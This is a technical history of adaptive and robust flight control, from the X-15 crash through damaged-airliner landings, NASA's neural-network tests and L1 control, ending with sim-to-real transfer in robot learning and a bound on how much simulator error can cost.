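The last flight of the third X-15 killed its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to that date to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The times below come from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr).

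| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The B-52 releases the X-15 at 45,000 feet |
| 10:31:07 | A motor in a wingtip experiment starts arcing and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system until 10:33:53 |
| 10:31:34 | Adams switches his attitude display to a mode that pilots used only occasionally |
| 10:31:40 | A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre begins. The aircraft banks too far and its heading starts to drift |
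| 10:32:28 | Adams reports that the pitch and roll dampers have disengaged |
| 10:33:05 | Adams takes direct control of the thrusters with a second stick |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin in a 45° inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The tail surfaces start to swing back and forth at their maximum speed |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The electrical fault put noise in the filter's band, which made the adaptive system keep lowering the gain. Inside the atmosphere this would have mattered little, because the aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain. But the MH-96 also used its gain as a sign of thin air. When the gain rose above 90%, it switched on the small rockets that steer the aircraft above the atmosphere, and when the gain fell below 60%, it switched them off. According to Thompson and Welsh, the noise kept these rockets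 off for most of the time that Adams needed them, and no cockpit indicator showed this.

Adams's own error was to turn the aircraft further off course after he took over the thrusters by hand, until it was flying sideways at about 240,000 feet and entered the spin. Barshi and colleagues find that his inputs would have made sense if the display had still been in its normal mode. The original accident board also raised the possibility of spatial disorientation, a false sense of which way the aircraft is pointing or moving. Barshi and colleagues call this speculation, and found no evidence that it affected Adams during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. He could still have been disoriented in the final minute, but a misread display is enough to explain his inputs. Ground controllers, who had seen erratic data since 10:31:07, told Adams at 10:33:01 that his heading looked good. Barshi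 and colleagues think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if the controllers had aborted it when the malfunctions appeared.

The adaptive system contributed most to the accident after Adams or the aircraft's natural stability had stopped the spin. The spin's large commands and rotation rates had hidden the usual signs of excessive gain, and all the gains had climbed to their maximum. As the air thickened, the pitch loop became unstable and the tail swung through 20° at 26° per second, its maximum speed. The tail therefore couldn't respond to new commands, which left Adams without effective pitch or roll control. Barshi and colleagues conclude that loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft. They add that Adams could probably have prevented it by disengaging the MH-96 when he changed sticks, as the procedure required.

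Thompson and Welsh held the adaptive principle partly responsible for the final oscillation. Faster actuators, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would also have prevented it, but in their view the whole purpose of the adaptive system was to cope with such practical imperfections.

Four decades later, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft and its MH-96 controller in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*. They modelled the electrical fault as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15° off its heading, left its planned path near peak altitude and went into a rapid roll, while the gain oscillated. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, the aircraft recovered from the same fault and completed the flight.

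The 2008 paper concludes that such a controller would have flown all 200 or so X-15 flights safely, which goes well beyond this evidence. The 80% loss is an assumption, and a rather different fault from the disarmed thrusters that Thompson and Welsh describe. The simulation also replaces the pilot with an automatic controller, so it leaves out the risk of someone misreading a display. The paper limits how far the simulated tail surfaces can move but gives no limit on how fast, although the speed limit was central to the real accident. The simulation does show that a sudden asymmetric fault could have defeated the MH-96, which had only one gain per axis to adjust.

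### Following a reference model

The modern replacement descends from a different idea of the 1950s. The MH-96 compared the aircraft with a model, but adjusted its gain according to an oscillation. In model reference adaptive control, the comparison itself drives the adjustment. The designer specifies a reference model that responds to commands as the real system should, and the tracking error e is the real output minus the model's output. Whitaker and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed in 1958 to change each controller parameter θ according to what became known as the MIT rule:

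dθ/dt = −γ·e·∂e/∂θ

Here ∂e/∂θ is the change in the error per unit change in θ, and γ sets the speed of adaptation. Since e·∂e/∂θ is the slope of ½e², the rule moves θ in the direction that reduces the squared error. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, note that the same kind of gradient descent appeared at about that time in pattern recognition and early neural networks.

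The weakness of the rule is that it treats θ as constant while the effect of θ is still working its way through the system. Take a system y″ + y′ + y = bθr, where r is the command and b is positive but unknown, and a reference model y_m″ + y_m′ + y_m = r. For a constant command the model settles at y_m = r, and ∂e/∂θ is b·r. Absorbing this b into γ, the rule becomes dθ/dt = −γ·r·e. Subtracting the model from the system gives e″ + e′ + e = (bθ − 1)r, and differentiating once more gives

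e‴ + e″ + e′ + γbr²·e = 0

Solutions of this equation die away only if γbr² is below 1. If γb is 0.5, a command r of 1 makes γbr² equal to 0.5, and the loop is stable. A command of 2 raises γbr² to 2 and the error oscillates with growing amplitude, so a pilot could destabilise such a system by pushing the stick twice as far.

### What the Lyapunov law proves

In the 1960s several engineers started from the proof of stability and worked back to the rule. *Adaptive Control* (2024) credits Butchart and Shackcloth with the first such design and Parks with its generalisation in 1966. They used a Lyapunov function, a quantity that, like energy in a system with friction, is never negative and never increases. The method is easiest to follow for a first-order system:

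dx/dt = a·x + b·u

The constants a and b are unknown, except for the sign of b. The reference model is dx_m/dt = −m·x_m + m·r, with m positive. (The MH-96's pitch model corresponds to m = 2 per second.) The controller issues the command u = θ₁x + θ₂r. It would match the model exactly if its parameters had the ideal values θ₁\* = −(m + a)/b and θ₂\* = m/b, which nobody knows. Write p₁ and p₂ for the differences between the actual and ideal parameters. Subtracting the model from the system then gives the behaviour of the tracking error e = x − x_m:

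de/dt = −m·e + b(p₁x + p₂r)

Now define a quantity that combines the tracking error with the parameter errors:

V = ½e² + (|b|/2γ)(p₁² + p₂²)

The ideal values are constant, so p₁ and p₂ change at the same rates as θ₁ and θ₂, and

dV/dt = −m·e² + b·e(p₁x + p₂r) + (|b|/γ)(p₁·dθ₁/dt + p₂·dθ₂/dt)

The middle term can have either sign. The designer removes it by choosing

dθ₁/dt = −γ·sign(b)·e·x and dθ₂/dt = −γ·sign(b)·e·r

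which leaves dV/dt = −m·e². The designer can't calculate V, since it contains the unknown ideal values, but the adaptation law needs only e, x, r and the sign of b.

Because V never increases, the tracking error and both parameters stay bounded for any bounded command. V also can't fall below zero, so the integral of m·e² over all time is at most V's starting value. The error's rate of change is also bounded, which rules out ever-narrower spikes, so e must tend to zero. Unlike the MIT rule, this method guarantees that result for any adaptation speed γ and any size of command.

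The proof assumes that the system is first order, that a and b are constant, that the sensor measures x perfectly and that nothing disturbs the system. The designer must also know the sign of b. With the wrong sign, the law moves the parameters in the wrong direction, so it offers no protection against the reversed ailerons of flight KC1388. The theorem doesn't limit how long the error takes to shrink. It does bound the largest error, but the bound depends on how wrong the initial parameters were, which the designer doesn't know. For higher-order systems where sensors measure only the output, Annaswamy and Fradkov list further conditions. For example, the designer must know the order of the system, and the system's zeros must be stable, which excludes many systems that first move the wrong way after a command.

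The proof also does not show that the parameters reach their ideal values. For example, if a = 1, b = 1 and m = 2, the ideal values are −3 and 2. If the command stays at 1, x settles at 1 too, and the error is zero whenever θ₁ + θ₂ = −1. The values −2 and 1 also meet this condition. If the parameters reach them, adaptation stops, and when the command next changes, the system responds with a time constant of one second instead of half a second.

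To identify both parameters, the signals have to vary enough to tell them apart. The formal condition is persistent excitation. With φ standing for the vector (x, r), there must be some window of length T and some α > 0 such that

∫ φφᵀ dτ ≥ α·I

over every window, where I is the identity matrix. Under a constant command φ stays at (1, 1), so the data reveal the sum of the two parameters and nothing about their difference. A sine-wave command is enough in this case, because x lags behind r and the ratio between them keeps changing. An aircraft in steady cruise offers little such variation, and deliberately shaking it to learn more has costs of its own. Annaswamy and Fradkov stress that good tracking does not require correct parameters. That is reassuring while conditions last, but the controller may hold poor values when they change.

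### The Rohrs counterexample

By about 1980 theorists had extended the stability proofs to a wide class of systems. Charles Rohrs and colleagues then showed, in work first presented in 1982 and published in full in 1985, how little it takes to break the assumptions. Their designer believes that the system is 2/(s + 1), or dy/dt = −y + 2u, and chooses the reference model 3/(s + 3). The real system contains an additional fast element:

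y = 2/(s + 1) · 229/(s² + 30s + 229) · u

The extra element settles in a fraction of a second, much as a good actuator would. With the command u = −K·y + θ₂·r, the ideal values for the simplified system are K = 1 and θ₂ = 1.5, and these work well on the real one. The simplified system would be stable for any positive K. The real system, with K held fixed, obeys

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458K = 0

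and is stable only while 31 × 259 exceeds 229 + 458K, which means K below about 17. At that limit it oscillates at √259, or 16.1 radians per second. The Lyapunov law places no ceiling on K.

A command with a strong component at 16.1 radians per second can push K past the limit. At this frequency the fast element adds so much lag that the output moves exactly opposite to the input, as if b had changed sign. The law raises θ₂ to bring the output closer to the model, but this makes the reversed response larger, and K rises too.

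A disturbance can do the same under a perfectly ordinary constant command. In this notation the law is dK/dt = γ·e·y and dθ₂/dt = −γ·e·r. If adaptation is slow, θ₂ settles only when the average of e is zero. Since y = y_m + e and y_m is constant, the average of e·y is then

y_m · average(e) + average(e²) = average(e²)

The gain K grows at a rate of γe², where e is the tracking error. This rate is positive whenever any disturbance remains, so K keeps rising. With a sinusoidal sensor disturbance of amplitude 0.5 at 16.1 radians per second, the average of e² is at least 0.125, so K rises on average by at least 0.125γ per second. Nothing seems wrong for a long time, because the average tracking error is zero, but the loop goes unstable when K reaches 17.

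Researchers repaired the law in several ways, each of which gives up part of the original guarantee:

- A dead zone stops adaptation while |e| is below a threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.6 would prevent the drift at the ideal gain, where the disturbance produces errors of about 0.53. The designer has to know how large disturbances can be, and the controller no longer corrects errors smaller than the threshold.
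- Projection keeps each parameter within a range fixed in advance. A ceiling of 10 on K would stop the drift well short of 17, but choosing it requires some idea of where the real limit lies.
- Leakage adds a pull towards zero, as in dK/dt = γ(e·y − σK). The drift stops where the two terms balance. The same pull also acts on a correct value of K, so e no longer tends to zero even when there is no disturbance.

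Annaswamy and Fradkov compare such changes to regularisation in machine learning, which also discourages extreme parameter values. They also describe an approach that keeps the original law and relies on persistently exciting commands. The Rohrs example shows that these commands must also stay at frequencies where the designer's model is accurate. With the repairs, theorists could prove that signals stay bounded and that errors are proportional to the size of the disturbances and modelling errors. This guarantee is weaker than zero error, but it applies to machines that people can build.

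### Scheduled and fixed gains

Robust control deals with neglected dynamics by designing one fixed controller for a whole set of possible systems. Let P be the designer's model and P(1 + Δ) the real system, so that Δ is the relative error of the model at each frequency. By the small-gain theorem, which George Zames developed in the 1960s, a fixed K that stabilises the model also stabilises the real system if Δ is itself stable and

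|Δ·T| < 1 at every frequency, where T = KP/(1 + KP)

For the Rohrs system with K fixed at 1, the largest value of |Δ·T| is about 0.21, so the neglected dynamics could be nearly five times as large without causing instability. The engineer can check this before the machine moves, using only a bound on Δ. This robustness reduces performance, as halving k did in the first section.

Gain scheduling recovers much of that performance. Engineers approximate the aircraft by a linear system at each of many combinations of speed and altitude, design a fixed controller for each, and have the autopilot move between them as the measurements change. If b is proportional to dynamic pressure, the schedule makes k inversely proportional to it. Speed and altitude need to change slowly compared with the aircraft's response, because an aircraft that is stable at every scheduled condition may not be stable when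 it moves quickly between them. Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, later added an adaptive part to a scheduled controller, and their proof that the system's behaviour stays bounded also requires commands that change slowly enough.

Both approaches suit certification because an inspector can know the gains in advance. Engineers can calculate the stability margins for each entry in a schedule and confirm them in flight, and the aircraft will use the same gain whenever it returns to the same speed and altitude. The MH-96's gain at a given speed and altitude depended on recent turbulence, electrical noise and stick movements, so a successful test was weaker evidence about the next flight under the same conditions. A Lyapunov-based controller has the same problem, since its parameters depend on everything that has happened since it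 was switched on. Its proof covers all those histories, but only for systems that satisfy the assumptions. Hovakimyan's lecture slides on later flight-control work still list verification and certification among the challenges for adaptive control.

Thompson and Welsh had reached a similar position by 1970, on practical grounds. The fixed-gain X-15s had handled satisfactorily to beyond Mach 6, and designers could schedule the gain or provide a few fixed levels where one was not enough. They advised choosing an adaptive system only if it had distinct advantages over a well-designed simpler one, which was true for few aircraft at the time. However, a schedule based on airspeed and altitude cannot adjust for a jammed tail surface or a missing piece of wing. NASA later returned to adaptive control to handle failures of this kind.

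## Pilots and adaptive controllers in damaged aircraft, 1989 to the 2010s

On 19 July 1989, a fan disk in the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10, broke apart at 37,000 feet. The damage drained all three of the hydraulic systems that move the control surfaces, leaving the crew without any normal flight controls. They spent the next 44 minutes steering with the two remaining engines, one under each wing. The *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990) by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes how the crew found out what they could still control.

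The aircraft entered a descending right turn that neither the first officer nor the captain could stop with the normal controls. The captain then reduced thrust on the left engine, and the wings rolled level. Unequal thrust turns the nose slightly away from the direction of flight, which makes an airliner with swept, upward-angled wings roll. The damage had changed the aircraft's dynamics somewhat, but it had changed the control interface far more, since the crew now had to use two throttles in place of the yoke, the pedals and the tail trim.

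A DC-10 instructor who was travelling as a passenger offered to help, and the captain gave him the throttles. He worked them with both hands, because the aircraft kept pulling to the right and the engines needed different settings. He also had to control a slow rise and fall called the phugoid, in which an aircraft trades height for speed and back again. Let h be the height above steady level flight and v₀ the steady speed. If thrust balances drag, then v² = v₀² − 2gh. Lift is proportional to v², so the vertical acceleration is

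h″ = g(v²/v₀² − 1) = −(2g²/v₀²)·h

This is an undamped oscillation with a period of π√2·v₀/g, or about 50 seconds at 215 knots (111 m/s). That is close to the NTSB's figure of about a minute.

Normally the elevators damp this motion so easily that pilots don't notice it. If the engines are mounted below the wings, a pilot can also damp it by adding thrust during each descent and reducing thrust during each climb, since extra thrust pitches the nose up. But a correction that takes effect a quarter of a period late, here 12 to 15 seconds, no longer damps the motion, and a somewhat later one makes it larger. The NTSB estimated that thrust changes could take 20 to 40 seconds to produce the manoeuvres needed for landing, compared with several seconds for the elevators and ailerons. The crew therefore had to base their corrections on where the aircraft was going to be. Participants in the tracking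 experiments of the 1960s had to anticipate in the same way, but over fractions of a second.

They reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, and headed for a closed 6,600-foot runway because turning left towards the longer one was very difficult. In the last 20 seconds the aircraft averaged 215 knots and sank at 1,620 feet per minute. About 100 feet above the ground, the nose pitched down and the right wing dropped. The wingtip struck first and the aircraft broke up. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived and 112 died, one of them a month later.

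The NTSB then had airline captains, instructors and test pilots fly the same failure in a DC-10 simulator that engineers had checked against the flight recorder data. These pilots could control speed, touchdown point, direction, attitude or descent rate separately, but found it virtually impossible to control them all at once. The NTSB called the manoeuvre "not trainable" and concluded that the damaged aircraft could be flown but not successfully landed on a runway. It also said that the crew had greatly exceeded reasonable expectations. The crew had no procedure to follow because the manufacturer, the airline and the regulator had all considered a total hydraulic failure too unlikely to need one.

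Flight 232 is good evidence that experienced people can find a new way to control a machine, but weaker evidence that they can then control it well, since the crew never achieved stable flight. The crew also had a lot of relevant knowledge. The captain alone had flown the DC-10 for 7,190 hours.

On 22 November 2003, a missile hit a DHL cargo aircraft, an Airbus A300, at about 8,000 feet after take-off from Baghdad. According to AIN's *DHL crew saves A300B4 after SAM hit takeoff* (2007), the explosion and fire destroyed much of the left wing's structure, and about a minute later the crew had no ailerons, elevators or rudder. FlightGlobal's *Story emerges of how DHL crew controlled stricken A300 to a landing* adds that they had lost the flaps and slats, though both engines kept running. The three crew members landed back at Baghdad on thrust alone, ran off the runway into sand, and survived.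 Their landing shows that it is sometimes possible to land on thrust alone, which is consistent with the NTSB's conclusion because that concerned a different aircraft with different damage.

These two flights are well known partly because so many people survived. *Development and Flight Test of an Emergency Flight Control System* (Burcham, Burken and colleagues, 1997) reports that in a 25-year period, crews of at least five aircraft types needed the throttles to control the aircraft in an emergency. Most of those emergencies ended in a crash, and the crashes of a Boeing 747, a DC-10 and a C-5A military transport killed more than 1,200 people.

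### Steering with the engines by computer

NASA first measured how well pilots could fly using only manual throttle control. In many aircraft types, they could hold direction and flight path to within a few degrees, but landing safely on a runway was extremely difficult. In a 1992 test on the MD-11, a successor to the DC-10, only one of four low approaches might have been suitable for a landing.

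Burcham and colleagues' remedy, the propulsion-controlled aircraft system, put a computer between the pilot and the engines. The pilot used the existing autopilot knobs to select a flight path angle γ_c and a direction over the ground ψ_c. Leaving out limits and filters, the computer calculated

thrust change on both engines = K₁(γ_c − γ) + K₂∫(γ_c − γ)dt − K₃·(pitch rate)

difference in thrust = K₄(φ_c − φ) − K₅·(roll rate) − K₆·(yaw rate)

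where φ is the bank angle and φ_c, the desired bank angle, depends on the error in direction. The pitch-rate term damps the phugoid. A study by the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, predicted that such a system could raise the phugoid's damping ratio from 0.02 to 0.55. At the lower value, each swing is about 12% smaller than the one before, and at the higher value about 98% smaller.

Warwick dates similar flights with an F-15 fighter to April 1993. The MD-11 first landed on 29 August 1995, touching down 25 feet left of the centreline and sinking at 4.5 feet per second, but only after the safety pilot briefly raised the nose with the elevator. On the second landing, the safety pilot did not intervene. A thermal tipped the aircraft to a bank of 8° at 100 feet, but the system corrected it. The aircraft landed on the centreline, sinking at 4 feet per second, compared with 27 feet per second for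 Flight 232.

The MD-11's hydraulics were working during these landings, but the pilots did not move the control surfaces. In a separate test at altitude, they switched off all three hydraulic systems and flew for 25 minutes. The control system worked normally, but the simulator had predicted that losing hydraulic pressure would raise the steady speed by about 20 knots, and the speed instead fell by about 20 knots. NASA also flew one approach with both rudders offset by 1.5° to imitate Flight 232's pull to one side. The aircraft stayed well lined up until the pilot broke off the approach at 200 feet, as planned.

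That pilot had flown only a few simulator approaches before he arrived, and his earlier attempts, in turbulence, had gone less well. He gave up on the first when he was 200 feet to the left of the runway, and on the second he crossed the runway threshold at a height of 300 feet. On the third, he noticed a mild tendency toward pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections and the aircraft's delayed responses reinforce each other. The system turned the aircraft so sluggishly that he had to learn when to stop turning the knob. New pilots needed three or four approaches to adjust in turbulence.

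In smooth air, all 16 demonstration pilots flew good approaches on their first attempt when the system automatically followed the airport's radio landing beam. A simulator crew who had never seen the system used a written notice to engage it and followed the beam down to 20 feet. Burcham and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots need little training. In the simulator test, however, the aircraft then floated along most of the runway and the crew had to go around, so the test ended without a landing.

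The propulsion system was not adaptive. Its designers knew in advance which controls would be missing, worked out how thrust would move the aircraft, and tuned the gains over several flights. This approach works well for failures that someone has foreseen. Defense Daily's *System enables safe landings with total failure of normal flight controls* reports that the Baghdad attack increased interest in the system, eight years after the first landing.

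### A neural network and a jammed tail

NASA's NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15, tested whether a controller could discover a failure for itself. It used a reference model, as in the previous section, and a technique called dynamic inversion. The designers approximate the aircraft as dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where x describes its motion and u the positions of its control surfaces. If the reference model calls for an acceleration a_c, the controller solves for the surface positions that should produce it:

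u = B⁻¹(a_c − Ax)

An ordinary feedback controller corrects the remaining error. Damage makes A or B wrong, so a neural network adds a further correction, the weighted sum w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … of input signals such as pitch and roll commands. The weights change in flight according to

dwᵢ/dt = −G(Z·φᵢ + L·|Z|·wᵢ)

where Z is a learning signal calculated from the tracking error, G sets the speed of learning, and the L term is a form of leakage. The network's dead zones covered errors up to 120% of those seen on a healthy aircraft in simulation.

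*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes flights with a frozen left stabilator, one of the two moving tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. With it frozen, pulling the stick produced half the expected pitching force and more roll than pitch. Two test pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is excellent and 10 means the pilot will lose control.

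The network improved the pitch response in some flights. For one pilot, it made the aircraft noticeably less sluggish and cut the unwanted roll by about 30%. But the other pilot twice had a sideways pilot-induced oscillation with the network on and rated the roll handling 7, which indicates a major deficiency. With the surface jammed 4° from its normal position, the same pilot had no oscillation and gave a 4. The three jam positions had nearly the same effect on the aircraft's response to small stick movements, so the difference in handling must have come mostly from what the network had learned.

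Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the trouble to a weight that fed roll commands into pitch. A larger value of a second weight would have cancelled the first weight's harmful effect on roll, but the second weight had stopped changing because the roll errors stayed inside its dead zone, even during the oscillation.

Burken, Hanson and colleagues explain in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* why the dead zones were so large. One of the network's inputs included the feedback controller's output, which is calculated from the error. The product Z·φ therefore behaved much like the error squared and kept pushing the weight in one direction, as in the Rohrs counterexample. Delays of about 50 to 60 milliseconds between the computers kept the error from disappearing, and as the weight grew, it could cause oscillations that made it grow faster.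 The designers had used weight limits and large dead zones to contain this growth, but the dead zones also blocked learning that the aircraft needed.

The redesign removed that input, shrank the dead zones and slowed learning during violent manoeuvres. In bank-to-bank turns with the surface jammed, the largest roll-rate error was 7° per second, compared with about 14° without adaptation and at least that much with the first network. On a scale where lower is better, the average rating for precise formation flying was 4 without adaptation, 5 with the first network and 3 with the second.

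Those averages seem to rest on very few ratings. The 4 matches the mean of three ratings in the earlier report, and the 5 matches the mean of two, a 3 and a 7. Burken and colleagues say that a definitive rating would require more data. The halved roll error is stronger evidence, although human pilots don't repeat their stick movements exactly.

The three ratings without adaptation also show human learning. One pilot first gave the jammed aircraft a 5 for precise flying and complained of severe oscillation. On a later date, with the same failure and still without adaptation, he gave it a 3. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that the pilots had unconsciously begun to move the stick diagonally, which cancelled some of the roll. The pilot and the network were thus adapting to the same fault at once. Moving the stick diagonally also makes the pitch and roll signals rise and fall together, so a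 network has more difficulty telling their effects apart.

### Limiting how fast adaptation can act

L1 adaptive control, which Chengyu Cao and Naira Hovakimyan introduced in the 2000s, addresses the oscillation problem by separating the speed of learning from the speed of action. Suppose the aircraft obeys

dx/dt = −m·x + b(u + σ)

where σ stands for everything the designer got wrong, including damage. The controller runs a predictor with the same equation and an estimate σ̂, and quickly adjusts σ̂ until the prediction matches the sensors. Cancelling σ̂ directly would send its fastest variations to the control surfaces, so the controller first smooths it with a low-pass filter C:

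u = r − C·σ̂

Here r is the command. The filter removes frequencies at which the actuators lag and the designer's model is poor, the same frequencies that caused the trouble in the Rohrs example. As a result, the controller can't cancel rapid changes in σ. The theory bounds the error if the filter passes high enough frequencies for the expected uncertainty, so the designer still needs to know roughly how wrong the model might be. But passing higher frequencies reduces the delay the loop can tolerate.

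NASA flew such a controller in 2010 on a remotely piloted jet, a 5.5% scale model of an airliner. Engineers used software to make the model less stable, and the controller kept it flyable. Later tests carried test pilots on a Learjet whose computers can make it handle like other aircraft. The controller largely restored the intended handling when the simulated dynamics changed. Harmful oscillation like that seen on the NF-15B was not prominent in the results. But experimenters had chosen the changes in advance, and safety pilots could switch the controller off, so these flights are weak evidence of how it would perform in an arbitrary accident.

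When an airliner's autopilot can no longer cope, it usually disengages. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, point out that this may return control to the pilot at the worst possible time. They propose showing the pilot how much of each actuator's range remains, calculated as 1 − |u|/u_max. The pilot can then take over before the range runs out, or supervise an adaptive autopilot and give it an estimate of how much effectiveness the actuators have lost. In simulations with an airline pilot and several students, these arrangements reduced tracking errors. However, the participants had trained for the task, so the simulations don't show how a surprised crew would perform.

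### Licences for one type of aircraft

Aviation regulators treat flying skill as only partly transferable between aircraft. In the United States, the pilot in command of a jet, or of any aeroplane over 12,500 pounds (5,670 kg), needs a type rating, a qualification for that model or a group of closely related ones. The captain of Flight 232 had 29,967 hours with United and ratings for the DC-10 and the Boeing 727, but he could not have commanded a 747 without another rating. To carry passengers, pilots must also have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, in the same type if it requires a rating, and airlines test them regularly.

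Pilots who move between variants of one aircraft type need differences training, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grades from A to E. Level A can be a handout, level B adds aids such as computer lessons, and the higher levels use training devices, simulators or the aircraft itself. Level E normally means a separate type rating. Before pilots may carry passengers in a new variant, the FAA sets the level by comparing the variants and, where necessary, having pilots fly them to test how well their skills transfer.

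These rules suggest that people do not generalise freely. The pilots who adapted within about three seconds in the laboratory had practised on similar systems, and type training provides the same kind of preparation. A trained person can often cope with a change by using knowledge of how the machine works, if the effects of each command are visible soon enough. Experience helps much less when those effects are slow or misleading.

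The grading can also understate a difference. The FAA accepted level B training for 737 pilots moving to the 737 MAX, and Boeing's pilot manuals did not describe MCAS, a new function that could move the tail trim without pilot input. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, and MCAS repeatedly trimmed the nose down. The captain countered this more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. Neither pilot used the switches that disconnect the electric trim, and all 189 people on board died.

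A different crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they disconnected the trim and flew on to Jakarta. After a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, the FAA required pilots to complete simulator training before flying the MAX again.

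## Training one policy on many simulated systems, 1990s to 2019

In the 1990s, researchers in evolutionary robotics began to develop robot controllers in simulators. They generated small neural networks at random, scored each one on a task, bred new networks from the better ones with random changes, and repeated this for many generations. This was very slow on a real robot. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, cites an experiment that took 65 hours to evolve a controller that only avoided collisions. A simulator could run much faster, but the networks often came to depend on its errors.

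### Noise as a remedy for simulator errors

Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested how much random noise a simulator should contain in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995). They evolved controllers for the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, using no noise, the noise they had measured on the real robot, or twice that. At each noise level, they ran evolution five times for each of two tasks, avoiding obstacles and approaching a lamp. They scored out of ten how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulation. Controllers evolved with the measured noise averaged about 8 on both tasks, while those evolved with no noise or twice the measured noise averaged between 5.4 and 6.8.

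The marks were subjective, but two of the failures had clear causes. One controller, evolved without noise, circled the simulated room by always turning exactly 90°. The real robot's turns were never exactly 90°, and because the network was blind on one side, the robot hit objects. Another controller, evolved with doubled noise, drove towards the lamp only when noise happened to raise the readings of two light sensors at the same moment. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

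A controller can therefore also depend on noise that is always present. To prevent this, Jakobi proposed in 1997 changing the simulator between trials as well as adding noise within them. The designer first decides which features of the world the robot needs for its task and models those roughly. Everything else in the simulator is an artefact, and the designer varies it so widely between trials that no controller relying on it can score well consistently. The designer also varies the needed features, but only by about as much as the model might be wrong.

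Jakobi tested this on a T-shaped maze. The robot drove down a corridor, passed a light on its left or right, and had to turn to that side at the junction. The simulator was about 300 lines of code and contained no junction. At the end of the corridor, the simulated robot jumped into the middle of a second corridor, facing the wall. This left a solid wall behind it where the real maze has an opening, so the simulator made the sensor readings from that part of the wall high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest. The corridor width, starting angle, wheel speeds and sensor characteristics also varied. Evolution took about four hours of computing, compared with more than 17 months on a real robot. The real Khepera then turned the right way in all 60 trials, including 20 in a corridor 11 cm wide, although the simulated corridors were never narrower than 13 cm.

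The Khepera was an easy case, with very accurate motors and a few simple sensors. Jakobi also warned that if the simulator varies too much, no reliable controller will evolve.

### Why deep reinforcement learning needed simulators

Deep reinforcement learning made the shortage of real experience worse because it trains much larger networks by trial and error. Tobin, Fong and colleagues note in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that it often needs hundreds of thousands or millions of samples, which could take thousands of hours to collect on a robot. Early in training, the network's commands are also close to random and can damage the machine or whatever is near it.

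In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained policies for a robot arm, each of which needed about 100 million steps. A cluster of 100 processor cores simulated these steps in about eight hours. At 0.04 seconds a step, a real arm would have had to move for 46 days without a pause.

Policies trained this way can still fail immediately on real hardware. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, trained a network to swing up a pendulum hinged to a motorised cart. It worked in a noiseless simulator. In the laboratory, it switched the motor between nearly −10 and +10 volts in less than 0.05 seconds, the cart slipped, and a plastic wheel broke within about two seconds. A later version succeeded in every experiment, but they had both varied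 the simulator and added a filter to smooth the commands, so the success was not due to randomisation alone. Their policy for balancing an already upright pendulum needed neither change. Trained on one accurate model, it coped with taps that tilted the real pendulum by about 14°.

### How much a small simulator error can cost

Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and R_max, and a reward t steps ahead is weighted by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1. The return is then at most R_max(1 + γ + γ² + …) = R_max/(1 − γ).

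Let P_sim(s′) and P_real(s′) be the probabilities that the next state is s′, and let ε be the largest total-variation error. This means that the simulator never misjudges the probability of any event at the next step by more than ε, whatever the present state and command. For a given policy, write V_sim and V_real for the expected returns from a given state. The present reward is the same in both, so it cancels:

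V_sim − V_real = γ·Σ P_sim(s′)·[V_sim(s′) − V_real(s′)] + γ·Σ [P_sim(s′) − P_real(s′)]·V_real(s′)

Let D be the largest difference between the two returns from any state. The term containing V_sim(s′) − V_real(s′) is an average of such differences multiplied by γ, so its size is at most γD. The remaining term describes the effect of moving a probability of at most ε from some outcomes to others. Each move changes the return by at most R_max/(1 − γ), the whole range of possible returns. Therefore

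D ≤ γD + γεR_max/(1 − γ), which gives D ≤ γεR_max/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and R_max = 1, the bound is 99 and the highest possible return is 100. A policy that scores 100 in this fairly accurate simulator is therefore guaranteed a return of only 1 in reality.

The bound is pessimistic, but an error of this size can do real harm. Suppose the simulated robot never falls, while the real one has a 1% chance at each step of a fall that ends all further reward. The real return is then 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50, which is half the simulated return. The bound is even less informative when the dynamics contain no randomness. If the simulator puts the robot's hand a millimetre from where it really ends up, it assigns the true outcome zero probability, so ε is 1.

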